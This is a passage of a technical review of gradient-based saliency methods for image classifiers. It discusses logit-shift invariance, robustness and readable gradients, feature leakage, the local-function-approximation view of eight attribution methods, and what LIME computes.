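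With $\beta = 0$, which is the z+ rule, no terms are negative and the scores sum to 1. With $\beta = 1$ and 16 layers, the bound is about two billion. Real scores may be far below it, but large positive and negative scores can build up and cancel, and small differences between them can look like noise. In an occlusion test on 1,000 ImageNet images, setting $\beta$ too high made the maps worse at finding the regions that mattered to three networks, one of them a transformer. Alignment theory also gives reason to expect less clear maps when negative terms return, so the test does not settle which explanation is right.

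### How well trained networks fit

The theory has less support for trained networks, because Zheng and colleagues' measurements on VGG16 fit the right-angle and equal-length conditions less well after training.

Random vectors with many entries are nearly at right angles to each other. The typical cosine similarity between two random vectors with $p$ entries is about $1/\sqrt{p}$, which is 0.015 for a late VGG16 filter with 4,608 values and 0.19 for a first-layer filter with 27. The first layer has 64 filters, but at most 27 vectors with 27 entries can all be at right angles to each other. The condition therefore cannot hold exactly in that layer, whether or not the network is trained.

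Training then makes some filters similar and some much stronger than others. Biases are also a problem, because a unit with a large positive bias can be active even when its weights point away from the input. These effects don't remove alignment, but the theorems no longer give its size, so it has to be measured in a trained network.

*Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) suggests a way to find out which departures matter. It measures how well each convolutional layer's input patches can be recovered from its output, and compares a pretrained layer with a random layer that receives the same patches. The effect of training varies across models. The researchers then transferred one property of the trained weights at a time to random weights, such as the singular vectors, singular values or activation sparsity. Each property shifted recoverability in the same direction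 in every model.

The singular values are especially relevant because they are all equal in a layer whose weight vectors are at right angles and have equal length. Transferring the trained values to random weights therefore breaks this condition and leaves everything else about the weights random. Recovering a patch from a layer's output is a different task from producing a saliency map, and a layer could keep information that the backward pass does not show. But the same design would work for alignment, by changing one property at a time and measuring the cosine similarity between the map and the image.

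### What the maps could be used for

Zheng and colleagues propose studying a network's failures by comparing filtered maps from different layers. If a filtered map shows the input information that active units respond to, the comparison could show where that information changes. Suppose a network mislabels a photograph of a dog on grass. If the dog is visible in maps from the lower layers but fades in the upper ones, the upper layers are where to look for the cause. If the dog is already faint in the lower layers, the problem probably starts in the early filters.

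This use is more modest than naming the pixels behind a decision and fits the theory better, but it leaves the cause of the error open. The dog could fade the same way in photographs that the network classifies correctly, so the comparison needs correct cases as well as failures. Changing the suspected layer's activations and checking whether that corrects the label would be stronger evidence, because the map hardly depends on which class the user asks about.

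Zheng and colleagues also propose a score, Key Information Sufficiency, meant to measure whether the network has enough of the important input information to classify an image, and they connect it with classification errors. This link gives the theory some practical content, because someone can check whether images with low scores are misclassified more often. The obvious alternative is the network's own probability for its chosen class, which also tends to be lower when the network is wrong and requires no extra computation. The score would be useful for finding errors if it were low for some misclassified images that the network had assigned a high probability.

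A link between low scores and errors would not establish that missing information causes the errors. A small, blurred or partly hidden object could lower the score and, for separate reasons, make the image hard to classify. One could check this by comparing images in which the object has the same size and sharpness.

The article is also inconsistent about which dataset it used for one of its experiments. The dataset is CIFAR-10 (32×32-pixel pictures in ten classes) in the text, but ImageNet (much larger photographs in a thousand classes) in the figure caption. Anyone repeating the experiment needs to know which is right, and a result on CIFAR-10 would be weaker support for using the method on ordinary photographs.

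## Why are the gradients of some networks easier to read than others?

The plain gradient, which uses no special backward rule, looks like speckle for some networks and like a sketch of the object for others. The clearest gradients come from robust networks, whose outputs change little when the input changes slightly. Adversarial training, the usual way to make a network robust, searches for the small change to each training image that most increases the network's loss (its measure of error), then trains the network on the altered image. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) compares loss gradients across several architectures. The gradients look like noise in ordinary networks, but in robust networks they resemble the input and concentrate on its edges.

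### Adding the same function to every logit

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, start from a property of the softmax function. If we add the same function $g(x)$ to every logit, the probabilities stay exactly the same:

$$\frac{e^{f_c(x)+g(x)}}{\sum_k e^{f_k(x)+g(x)}} = \frac{e^{f_c(x)}}{\sum_k e^{f_k(x)}}.$$

Adding the same function $g$ to every logit adds the gradient of $g$ to every logit's gradient. For example, we could add $g = 10x_3$ to both logits of a network with three input pixels and two classes, where $f_{\text{cat}} = 2x_1$ and $f_{\text{dog}} = x_2$.

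| Gradient | Original network | After adding $g$ |
|---|---|---|
| Logit for "cat" | (2, 0, 0) | (2, 0, 10) |
| Logit for "dog" | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 10) |
| Difference between the logits | (2, −1, 0) | (2, −1, 0) |

The third pixel affects neither probability, but it now has the largest logit gradient for both classes. The gradient of the probability of "cat" is $P_{\text{cat}}P_{\text{dog}}$ times the last row, so this gradient doesn't change.

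The argument therefore applies to any map computed from a single logit, which includes the usual forms of the gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM. It does not apply to gradients of probabilities, of the loss, or of the difference between two logits. For log-probabilities, the general formula is

$$\nabla \log P_c = \nabla f_c - \sum_k P_k \nabla f_k,$$

which subtracts a weighted average over all classes, so anything the logits share cancels. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) proves a similar result for Grad-CAM. Before the final ReLU, a heat map computed from a class's probability is a weighted sum of the differences between that class's logit map and those of the other classes.

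Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, altered the network VGG19 by summing its activations in the top-left corner of the last pooling layer, multiplying the sum by 10 and adding it to every logit. For a photograph with a soccer ball, the Grad-CAM maps computed from the logits for "soccer ball" and "maze" both moved to the top-left corner. The maps computed from probabilities stayed the same.

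The evidence is a few example images, and the highlight appears in an unexpected place. The standard Grad-CAM formula averages gradients over all positions, so the added term should increase the weight of every feature map equally and highlight the regions where the network is most active. The experiment may have used a variant that keeps positions separate. Either way, the logit map can change while every prediction stays the same.

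Gradients of probabilities also have problems. Srinivas and Fleuret point out that adding a tiny, rapid wave $\varepsilon \sin(mx)$ to the loss can change its gradient greatly while hardly changing its value. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $m = 10{,}000$, the loss changes by at most 0.001 and the derivative by up to 10. This is a weaker objection, because the output does change slightly. Probability gradients also become very small when the network is confident. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, generally recommend probabilities but think logits may work better for methods that suffer from these small gradients, such as Grad-CAM.

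### The classifier as a model of images

If logit gradients could be almost anything, why do they usually show some structure? Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that a classifier contains an implicit density model, a description of how likely each image is within each class. If all classes are equally common, we can define

$$p(x \mid c) = \frac{e^{f_c(x)}}{Z},$$

where $Z$ is a constant that makes the density add up to one. Applying Bayes' rule to these densities gives back the softmax probabilities. Since $Z$ does not depend on $x$, the logit gradient equals $\nabla \log p(x \mid c)$, which statisticians call the score function. It gives the direction in which the image becomes more typical of the class, according to the network.

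The function $g$ multiplies the density of every class by $e^{g(x)}$, which changes how likely an image is under the network but does not change the odds between classes. Training a classifier only requires getting those odds right.

Srinivas and Fleuret's hypothesis is that gradients become readable when the implicit density is close to the true density of images. To test it, they trained versions of an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. One version used score matching, which pushes the logit gradients towards the score function of real images by minimising the average of

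$$\operatorname{trace}\bigl(\nabla^2 f_c(x)\bigr) + \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \nabla f_c(x)\rVert^2.$$

The first term is low when the logit has a peak at a real image, and the second is low when the logit is nearly flat there. An "anti-score-matching" version pushed the first term up to make the density worse. Another version only penalised large gradients.

Srinivas and Fleuret judged the densities by following the logit gradient uphill from random inputs and checking how often a separately trained classifier recognised the result as the intended class.

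| Training | Accuracy on real images | Generated images recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.0% | 59.5% |
| Score matching | 72.2% | 72.8% |
| Penalty on large gradients | 76.6% | 80.1% |
| Anti-score-matching | 74.9% | 16.4% |

The gradient maps followed the same broad pattern, looking clearer with score matching or the gradient penalty and noisiest with anti-score-matching. Srinivas and Fleuret also replaced the lowest-scoring pixels with the image's average colour and measured accuracy, which fell least for the two networks with clearer maps. Those networks might just tolerate damaged images better, so a second test used every network's maps to choose which pixels to remove from the ordinary network's images. The ordinary network's accuracy again fell least with the clearer maps, even compared with its own map. This complicates using the test as evidence for an explanation method,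 because a map can do well without describing the network being tested.

The hypothesis has other difficulties. The gradient penalty produced the most recognisable images, although it isn't designed to model density. The ordinary network also gave noisy images a higher density than real ones, so a good implicit density can hardly explain whatever structure its gradients have. Srinivas and Fleuret leave open why ordinary training would produce such a density.

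Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, varied the amount of density modelling more finely. They trained 11 networks with the same architecture, changing only the balance between classifying images ($\alpha = 0$) and modelling their density ($\alpha = 1$). They compared the attribution maps with maps of where people had clicked to mark the informative parts of a photograph. Agreement was highest at $\alpha = 0.3$ and lower at both ends, so some density modelling does make maps look more like human ones, but too much can reduce the resemblance. The clicks record what people find informative, which may differ from what the network uses.

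### Robustness away from real images

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, offer a geometric explanation. Most combinations of pixel values look like static, and real images are thought to occupy a thin, curved surface within the space of all possible images, called the data manifold. At any real image, we can split a small change $u$ into a part along the surface and a part $u_{\text{off}}$ at right angles to it. A network has off-manifold robustness if it responds little to the second part:

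$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\,[f(x+u_{\text{off}})-f(x)]^2}{\mathbb{E}\,[f(x+u)-f(x)]^2} \le \rho.$$

We can split the gradient in the same way. It has on-manifold alignment if only a small share of its squared length points off the surface:

$$\frac{\lVert \nabla f - \nabla^{\text{on}} f\rVert^2}{\lVert \nabla f\rVert^2} \le \rho.$$

The theorem is that the two conditions are equivalent for very small Gaussian noise, because $f(x+u) - f(x)$ is then approximately $\nabla f \cdot u$. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the average square of this product is $\sigma^2\lVert\nabla f\rVert^2$. Keeping only the off-manifold noise gives $\sigma^2$ times the squared length of the gradient's off-manifold part. Dividing one average by the other cancels $\sigma^2$ and leaves the second ratio.

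For example, suppose that real images have two pixels that are always equally bright. The functions $3x_1 + x_2$ and $2x_1 + 2x_2$ then agree on every real image. The first function's gradient, (3, 1), is the sum of an on-manifold part (2, 2) and an off-manifold part (1, −1), so 20 per cent of its squared length lies off the manifold. The second function's gradient, (2, 2), lies entirely on the manifold. A penalty on squared gradient length favours the second function, whose gradient has a squared length of 8 rather than 10, without reducing accuracy on real images.

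Srinivas and colleagues give essentially this argument for why robust training works. Reducing the off-manifold part of the gradient doesn't harm classification, but reducing the on-manifold part eventually makes the network insensitive to differences that matter for classification. They don't prove this for deep networks, but it leads to the testable prediction that too much robustness should lower accuracy.

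#### The signal manifold

A gradient could lie on the data manifold and still highlight an irrelevant background. Srinivas and colleagues therefore divide each image into a signal, which carries information about the class, and a distractor, which is independent of the class. Grass is a distractor if cats and dogs appear on it equally often. Removing the distractor from the data manifold leaves the signal manifold. A Bayes-optimal classifier gives the true probability of each class for every image, and Srinivas and colleagues argue that its gradient lies on the signal manifold.

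The proof uses the formula for log-probabilities above, with the true score function of each class in place of $\nabla f_c$. On the distractor's pixels, the score functions are the same for all classes, so they cancel as $g$ did. This step also requires the distractor to be unrelated to the signal within each class, which is a stronger assumption than the stated one. If the brightness of the light can be inferred from the grass, an optimal classifier can use the grass to correct the animal's colour, so the gradient on the grass is not zero.

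#### Three regimes of robustness

Srinivas and colleagues trained 18-layer ResNets on CIFAR-10 to be increasingly robust, by adversarial training, by adding noise or by penalising large gradients. They estimated the data manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images (here to 128 numbers) and reconstructs them. They measured readability by comparing the classifier's gradient with the score function from a diffusion model, an image generator that works by removing noise. For this comparison they used LPIPS, a measure of visual similarity based on the activations of another image network.

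| Regime | Response to off-manifold noise | Response to on-manifold noise | Accuracy | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak robustness | High | High | High | Noisy |
| Bayes-aligned robustness | Low | High | High | Most similar to the score function |
| Excessive robustness | Low | Low | Falls steeply | Less similar again |

All three training methods produced this pattern, and similarity also peaked and then declined on a version of ImageNet with 64×64-pixel images. The predicted loss of accuracy appeared when the response to on-manifold noise began to fall. Another test used handwritten digits with a letter "A" next to them as a distractor. An ordinary network responded less to noise on the letter than on the digit, and the gap was much larger for a robust network.

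However, the measurements of readability don't quite match the theorem. The result for Bayes-optimal classifiers concerns log-probabilities, but the experiments used logit gradients, in which distractors need not cancel. The main CIFAR-10 comparison used the sum of all the logit gradients. Subtracting the average logit from every logit would make this sum zero without changing any probability, so the comparison measures a part of the network that has no influence on its predictions. Srinivas and colleagues report no qualitative difference when they used a single class's logit instead, but its gradient also includes this part, which all the logits share.

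*Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) uses the theory to justify its choice of networks when searching for altered images that would change a prediction. The gradients of adversarially trained networks should keep the search close to real images.

#### Why robust gradients are sparse

Adversarial training also tends to produce sparse maps, in which most pixels score close to zero. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, trace this to the usual limit on the altered images, which lets every pixel change by up to $\varepsilon$. For a linear function with weights $w$, the worst such change moves the output by

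$$\varepsilon\,(|w_1| + |w_2| + \dots + |w_d|).$$

Penalising the sum of the weights' absolute values is known to push many weights to exactly zero. Lunk and colleagues prove that, for networks with one hidden layer, solutions to their training objective approach an optimal classifier that minimises this kind of penalty on the gradient plus a measure of complexity, as the numbers of training images and neurons grow and $\varepsilon$ shrinks at a suitable rate. Their objective exactly matches adversarial training only for certain loss functions.

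Sparse gradients and on-manifold gradients can differ. Suppose the first pixel is always twice as bright as the second, so real images have the form $(2t, t)$, and a linear model must output $4t$. A penalty on squared weights selects the gradient (1.6, 0.8), which lies on the manifold. A penalty on absolute weights selects (2, 0), which is sparser but has 20 per cent of its squared length off the manifold. The two theories also make different assumptions about the data. Lunk and colleagues require every point in the input space to have some probability, while Srinivas and colleagues assume that real images fill only a thin surface.

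### Do large gradients mark the pixels that matter?

In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) tested whether pixels with larger gradients matter more for the prediction. They rank the pixels of every image by gradient size and make two new datasets, one with only the top $k$ per cent of pixels and the other with only the bottom $k$ per cent. They then train a new network on each dataset. Their measure, DiffROAR, is the accuracy of the network trained on the top pixels minus the accuracy of the one trained on the bottom pixels. Random rankings score zero on average.

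Small ordinary fully connected networks scored above zero on photographs of house numbers but no better than random on pictures of clothing. Ordinary ResNets on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet scored below zero when $k$ was below 40 per cent, so the pixels with the smallest gradients were more useful than those with the largest. Robust networks scored clearly above zero, and more robust ones scored higher.

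DiffROAR measures what a new network can learn from the remaining pixels, but the original network may have used different ones. The new network might even learn from the pattern of missing pixels. Shah and colleagues therefore built BlockMNIST, a dataset in which the informative part of each image is known. Each image has a handwritten 0 or 1 in one half and a meaningless square pattern in the other, in random order. The networks reached 99.99 per cent accuracy, and blanking the pattern changed almost none of their predictions. Yet the gradients of ordinary networks highlighted both halves, while those of robust networks highlighted only the digit.

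When Shah and colleagues always put the digit at the top, ordinary gradients also highlighted only the digit. They call the original fault feature leakage, meaning that the gradient for one image also highlights places where the useful feature appears in other images.

They prove that leakage can occur in a simplified setting. Each input consists of $d$ blocks, and the label appears in one randomly chosen block from the first half. The other blocks contain only weak noise. Among infinitely wide networks with one hidden layer, at least one classifier that separates the classes by the largest possible margin has a loss gradient that is equally large in every block of the first half, including those that contain only noise, and zero in the second half. The freedom to add $g$ to the logits cannot cause this leakage, because the theorem concerns the loss gradient. The theorem proves only that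 such a classifier exists, but a trained network with 10,000 hidden units behaved the same way.

Whether leakage is an error depends on the question we are asking. Suppose an input has five positions, one of which contains 1 or −1 while the rest contain 0, and the label is the sign of the non-zero value. The function $x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + x_5$ classifies every input correctly. Its gradient is 1 at every position, which is accurate because a small change at any position has the same effect on the output. To find which position decided a given output, we can use gradient times input, which is non-zero only at that position.

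A more robust function could ignore any value between −0.35 and 0.35. It would also classify every input correctly, and its gradient would be non-zero only at the position with the label, because small changes elsewhere would have no effect. This gradient is easier to read than the first because it belongs to a different function.

### What a readable gradient is evidence of

Readable logit gradients prove very little about a classifier, because anyone can make them readable without changing its predictions. We could add the same function to every logit of any classifier, choosing one whose gradient outlines the objects in photographs, such as an estimate of the log density of natural images. If the function is large enough, the gradient maps become readable. Srinivas and Fleuret advise against using logit gradients to interpret a classifier. For people who must use them, Srinivas and Fleuret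 recommend networks trained with score matching or a gradient penalty, but accept that the maps are not directly related to how the network separates the classes.

A readable probability gradient cannot be planted this way, and it shows that the network responds little to meaningless changes in the pixels. But a noisy gradient may be just as accurate. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* that the noise reflects sharp changes in the function that a ReLU network computes. When they trained a network with a smoother version of the ReLU, the average spatial frequency of its gradient maps, a measure of graininess, fell from 0.390 to 0.202 on their scale. They used the plain gradient both times, so the difference came from the network.

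SmoothGrad also gives less grainy maps, but they show the gradients of a blurred copy of the network. Mehrpanah and colleagues use the term "explanation gap" for the difference between these gradients and those of the original network. They estimate the gap from the change in average frequency, which is a rough substitute because two unrelated maps can be equally grainy.

Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, found that adversarial training made saliency maps sparser but also made them change more relative to changes in the logits. Blurring some of the network's internal feature maps during adversarial training reduced this instability. In a 65-person study, participants rated the resulting saliency maps as more sufficient and trustworthy. Bhusal and colleagues measured faithfulness separately from these ratings. The link between robustness and readability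 may be limited to images. According to *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025), adversarial training can make explanations less faithful for other kinds of data, where robust features don't match patterns that people recognise.

People who are still choosing a network may reasonably prefer one with readable gradients, though this can mean lower accuracy. In Bhusal and colleagues' experiments on Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet, adversarial training lowered accuracy from 96.3 to 70.8 per cent. For a network already in use, a clear gradient map from an adversarially trained copy can't replace a map of the network itself, because the copy may rely on different features.

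## Do different methods approximate the same thing?

Two saliency methods can disagree about a prediction without either being wrong, as in the earlier example of income and a credit score. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) argue in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* that this happens because the methods describe the model over different sets of inputs. In their account, eight popular methods all perform local function approximation, which means they fit a simple model to the complex one around a given input and use the simple model's weights as the attribution.

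### One definition, eight methods

Let $f$ be the complex model, $x_0$ the input and $\mathcal{G}$ the class of simple models, which are linear for all eight methods. Random noise $\xi$ turns $x_0$ into an altered input $x_\xi$. The distribution of the noise, $\mathcal{Z}$, is the neighbourhood, because it determines which altered inputs count and how much. The explanation is the simple model with the smallest average loss:

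$$g^* = \arg\min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \mathcal{Z}}\; \ell(f, g, x_0, \xi).$$

The loss $\ell$ measures the mismatch between $f$ and $g$. By definition, its average must be zero exactly when $f$ and $g$ agree on every altered input in the neighbourhood. Some methods use the squared difference between the outputs. Others use gradient matching, the squared difference between the gradients of $f$ and $g$ with respect to the noise, which is unaffected by any constant gap between the outputs.

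In the table, C-LIME is a simplified LIME that adds noise to the features instead of removing them, and KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values by regression. The last column gives each method's attribution for $f(x) = x^2$ at $x = 1$, with 0 as the baseline.

| Method | Altered inputs | What the loss compares | Result for $x^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Input plus vanishingly small Gaussian noise | Gradients | 2 |
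| SmoothGrad | Input plus Gaussian noise | Gradients | 2 |
| C-LIME | Input plus Gaussian noise | Outputs | 2 |
| Gradient times input | Input multiplied by a number just below 1 | Gradients | 2 |
| Integrated Gradients | Input multiplied by a number between 0 and 1 | Gradients | 1 |
| LIME | Random features set to zero, with more weight on copies close to the original | Outputs | 1 |
| KernelSHAP | Random features set to zero, weighted to give Shapley values | Outputs | 1 |
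| Occlusion | One feature at a time set to zero | Drop in output | 1 |

Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients differ only in their neighbourhoods. Both multiply the input by a random number $\xi$ and fit a linear model to the original model's slope. Suppose the original model's output at the scaled input is $\xi^2$, so its slope is $2\xi$. The linear model has a constant slope, and the constant that minimises the average squared error is the average of $2\xi$. Integrated Gradients draws $\xi$ uniformly between 0 and 1, so this average is 1. Gradient times input draws $\xi$ from a narrow range just below 1, so the average approaches 2 as the range narrows towards 1.

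On a graph of $x^2$, the tangent at the input $x = 1$ has slope 2, and the straight line from the baseline $x = 0$ to the input has slope 1. At $x = 1.1$, where the true value is 1.21, the tangent gives 1.2 and the line from the baseline gives 1.1. At $x = 0$, the tangent gives −1, while the line from the baseline gives the true value, 0.

C-LIME and SmoothGrad share a neighbourhood but use different losses. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, proved that they nevertheless give the same attribution on average. With one feature, C-LIME fits a least-squares line through the noisy copies, and the slope of this line is the covariance of noise and output divided by the variance of the noise. For Gaussian noise, a result called Stein's lemma turns this into the average gradient:

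$$\frac{\mathrm{cov}\bigl(\varepsilon, f(x+\varepsilon)\bigr)}{\sigma^2} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f'(x+\varepsilon)\bigr].$$

C-LIME requires only the model's outputs, so people can use it when they have no access to gradients, but it needs more copies than SmoothGrad. In the bounds Agarwal and colleagues derived, the number of copies sufficient for C-LIME grows slightly faster than the number of features, while the number sufficient for SmoothGrad grows only with the logarithm of the number of features. On three datasets with 2 to 15 features, about 100 copies brought the two methods together. A colour image with 150,528 values would need far more, because an ordinary least-squares fit requires at least as many copies as weights.

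Occlusion fits the framework least well. It compares $g$ with the drop in output instead of with $f$, and each altered input determines exactly one weight. With $d$ features, the method sets $d$ weights from $d$ separate drops, so it doesn't approximate anything in the usual sense.

Han and colleagues compared seven existing methods with their own versions of them, using a network that predicts a country's life expectancy from 20 health and economic indicators. Each method's attributions were most similar to those of its matching version. This is a useful check on the algebra, but the agreement is expected because both versions compute the same formula.

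### How much the no-free-lunch theorem adds

Han and colleagues also prove what they call a no-free-lunch theorem. They define the distance between the model and the class of simple models as the worst error that even the best simple model makes somewhere:

$$d(f, \mathcal{G}) = \min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \max_{x} \; \ell(f, g, 0, x).$$

According to the theorem, any explanation $g^*$ whose error is at most $\varepsilon$ throughout one neighbourhood has a largest error of at least $d(f, \mathcal{G})$ in some other neighbourhood.

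In the proof, the new neighbourhood is the line segment from $x_0$ to the input where $g^*$ has its largest error. The largest error on this segment is therefore the largest error of $g^*$ anywhere, which cannot be smaller than that of the best simple model. For $x^2$ between 0 and 1, the best linear approximation is $x - \tfrac{1}{8}$, which is off by $\tfrac{1}{8}$ at 0, ½ and 1. Every other linear approximation is off by more somewhere between 0 and 1.

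This result adds little to the observation that a fit in one region can fail in another. The proof never uses $\varepsilon$, so the conclusion also holds for a line drawn at random. The bad neighbourhood may also be far from $x_0$, in a region where no real inputs occur. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) gives a stronger kind of result, that a polynomial of unlimited degree can have any given gradient at one point and still take arbitrary values at other chosen points.

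Han and colleagues found that the way they disturbed features decided which methods did best in their test. They disturbed the features that each method scored lowest and measured how much the output changed. The change should be small for a good method. When they set the features to zero, LIME, KernelSHAP, Occlusion, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input did best. When they added Gaussian noise instead, the gradient and SmoothGrad did best.

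They present this as an illustration of the theorem, but the same split appears in a linear model, where $d(f, \mathcal{G})$ is zero and the theorem rules nothing out. For $f = 3x_1 + x_2$ at the input (0.1, 1), setting $x_1$ to zero changes the output by 0.3, and setting $x_2$ to zero changes it by 1. Gradient times input gives exactly these scores. Adding 0.1 to $x_1$ changes the output by 0.3, and adding 0.1 to $x_2$ changes it by 0.1, in proportion to the gradient. The two groups of methods therefore measure different quantities even when every fit is perfect. An occlusion test favours methods that measure the effect of removing a feature, which is a reason to be careful with rankings based on such tests.

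### Choosing a method by model recovery

Han and colleagues propose a rule called model recovery to help users choose a method. If the complex model belongs to the class of simple models the method uses for explanations, the method must return the model itself for at least one noise distribution of its type. For example, a method that explains $f(x) = 2x$ with a linear model should return a slope of 2.

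The gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME pass. The other five methods return each weight multiplied by its feature's value, so at $x = 3$ they give 6. Han and colleagues confirmed this on 100 test points with a linear regression that predicts life expectancy, and found similar results with a logistic regression on loan data. They recommend the three passing methods for continuous features. For features that are either present or absent, they recommend LIME, KernelSHAP and Occlusion, because gradients make no sense for them. None of the eight methods suits features with more than two discrete values, so a user would have to design a new method by choosing a suitable noise distribution.

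The five methods fail because they compare $f$ at the altered input with $g$ at the noise itself, using $g(\xi)$ instead of $g(x_\xi)$. In the example, $g(\xi) = 6\xi$ equals $f(3\xi)$, so the loss is zero even though $g(x) = 6x$ and $f(x) = 2x$ are different functions. That loss is invalid by the framework's own definition. Han and colleagues suggest correcting it, but the correction turns gradient times input into the plain gradient and removes the multiplication by the input from Integrated Gradients. The claim that all eight methods approximate $f$ is therefore weaker than it first appears.

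The correction may not be enough for methods that only switch features on and off. For example, $\sin(\pi x)$ is 0 at both $x = 0$ and $x = 1$, so LIME, KernelSHAP and Occlusion give the feature a score of 0, even though the slope at $x = 1$ is about −3.14.

But a method that fails the rule isn't always at fault. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a model that predicts someone's capital in ten years from two investments, $C = 1.05x_1 + 10x_2$. Suppose the person puts 200,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second. The weights, 1.05 and 10, show which investment would return more on an extra dollar, while the products of weight and amount, 210,000 and 10,000, show how much each investment contributes to the predicted capital. Only the weights satisfy model recovery,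 whereas completeness, which the axiomatic derivations of Integrated Gradients and Shapley values assume, requires the products. Model recovery is a good guide for someone who wants to know the effect of small changes, but it doesn't justify choosing that question over the question of where the predicted capital comes from.

### The methods left out, and LRP

The framework does not cover guided backpropagation, DeconvNet, Grad-CAM, DeepLIFT or LRP, nor does it cover Grad-CAM++ and FullGrad, two other methods that use logit gradients. It also excludes methods that return only absolute values, because they cannot recover a negative weight.

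Han and colleagues exclude Grad-CAM as "model-independent", citing Srinivas and Fleuret's argument about adding the same function to every logit. But that argument applies equally to the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which they include. Grad-CAM maps also changed in the randomisation test, so they do depend on the model.

The reason for excluding DeepLIFT and LRP is better. Modified backpropagation can give different attributions for two networks that compute the same function, so the attribution cannot be an approximation of the function alone. But this isn't true of every LRP rule on every network. Ancona and colleagues studied LRP-ε, the basic rule with a small constant $\varepsilon$ in the denominator to avoid dividing by numbers close to zero. They showed that, apart from this constant, LRP-ε is gradient times input with the derivative $h'(z)$ of each non-linear function $h$ replaced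 by the ratio $h(z)/z$.

For a ReLU, the ratio equals the derivative: it is 1 when $z$ is positive and 0 when $z$ is negative. The basic rule therefore gives the same scores as gradient times input in ReLU networks, which *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) had already proved. DeepLIFT with a baseline of zero also gives these scores if the ReLU network has no biases. So two methods that Han and colleagues exclude can give the same scores as one they include.

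With other non-linear functions, the ratio and the derivative differ. For the hyperbolic tangent at $z = 2$, the ratio is 0.48 and the derivative is 0.07. The sigmoid function equals ½ at $z = 0$, so its ratio grows without limit near zero. Ancona and colleagues found that LRP-ε gave no meaningful attributions for networks that used the sigmoid.

The match is also exact only when $\varepsilon$ is zero, as *Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks* (2024) points out. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) used a fairly large value, 0.1, at which a neuron whose weighted input is 0.1 passes on only half of its relevance, while one whose weighted input is 2 passes on 95 per cent. The scores still resembled gradient times input and shared its implicit baseline of zero. For the linear layers of transformers, *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods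 for Transformer Language Models* (2025) recommends computing the rule through gradients, which needs no $\varepsilon$ because it involves no division.

### What LIME computes

Some researchers have worked out exactly what a single method returns. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) did this in *Explaining the Explainer* for the version of LIME that handles tables of numbers. Unlike the general framework, this version first divides each feature's range into bins, by default four that each contain a quarter of the data. It then draws random rows, weights them by their closeness to the row being explained, and fits a linear model on yes-or-no features that record whether each value falls in the same bin as that row's value.

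The weight of a random row $x$ is $\exp(-\lVert x - x_0 \rVert^2 / 2\nu^2)$, where $\nu$ is the kernel width. Garreau and von Luxburg assume that the model is linear, with coefficient $a_j$ on feature $j$, and that the random values are Gaussian with mean $\mu_j$ and variance $\sigma^2$. With enough random rows, their formula for LIME's coefficient is equivalent to

$$\beta_j = a_j \times (\text{mean of feature } j \text{ inside the bin} - \text{mean outside it}),$$

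where both means use the weighted rows. Features that the model doesn't use have $a_j = 0$ and get a score of zero, as they should.

Features that the model does use can also get zero. The weighted values of feature $j$ follow a bell curve centred at

$$\tilde\mu_j = \frac{\nu^2 \mu_j + \sigma^2 x_{0,j}}{\nu^2 + \sigma^2}.$$

A small kernel width puts the centre near the original value, and a large one puts it near the mean of the data. If the centre is exactly at the midpoint of the bin, the means inside and outside the bin are equal and the coefficient is zero, however large $a_j$ is.

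For example, suppose a feature has mean 0 and variance 1, its value in the row is 0.5, and the model multiplies it by 10. The bin runs from 0 to about 0.67. The formula gives a coefficient of about 1.3 with a kernel width of 1, zero with a width of 0.69, and about −1.1 with a width of 0.5. The negative coefficient is correct in that nearby values outside the bin tend to be higher than those inside, but few users would guess that the coefficient is based on this comparison.

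Garreau and von Luxburg showed that LIME can miss a feature the model uses. Their example was the model $10x_1 - 10x_2$ with eight unused features. With a kernel width of 1, LIME gave coefficients of about 11.4 for $x_1$ and −4.1 for $x_2$. With a width of 0.53, the second coefficient became zero and the first did not. They also proved that the fitted model is generally inaccurate at the row it is meant to explain, which is a problem for a method based on local approximation.

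The proof covers only linear models and uses different weights from the standard software. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, extended the analysis to the default weights and to some non-linear models, and found that coefficients can still cancel. They also showed that the explanation depends only on which bins the values fall into, so a small change in a value can change the explanation completely if it crosses a bin boundary.

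#### Images

For images, LIME divides the picture into patches of similar colour, called superpixels, and replaces random ones with their average colour. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, derived the limit of its coefficients for any bounded model. If the model is linear with weight $\lambda_u$ on pixel $u$, the coefficient of a superpixel is

$$\sum_{u} \lambda_u\,(x_u - \bar{x}_u),$$

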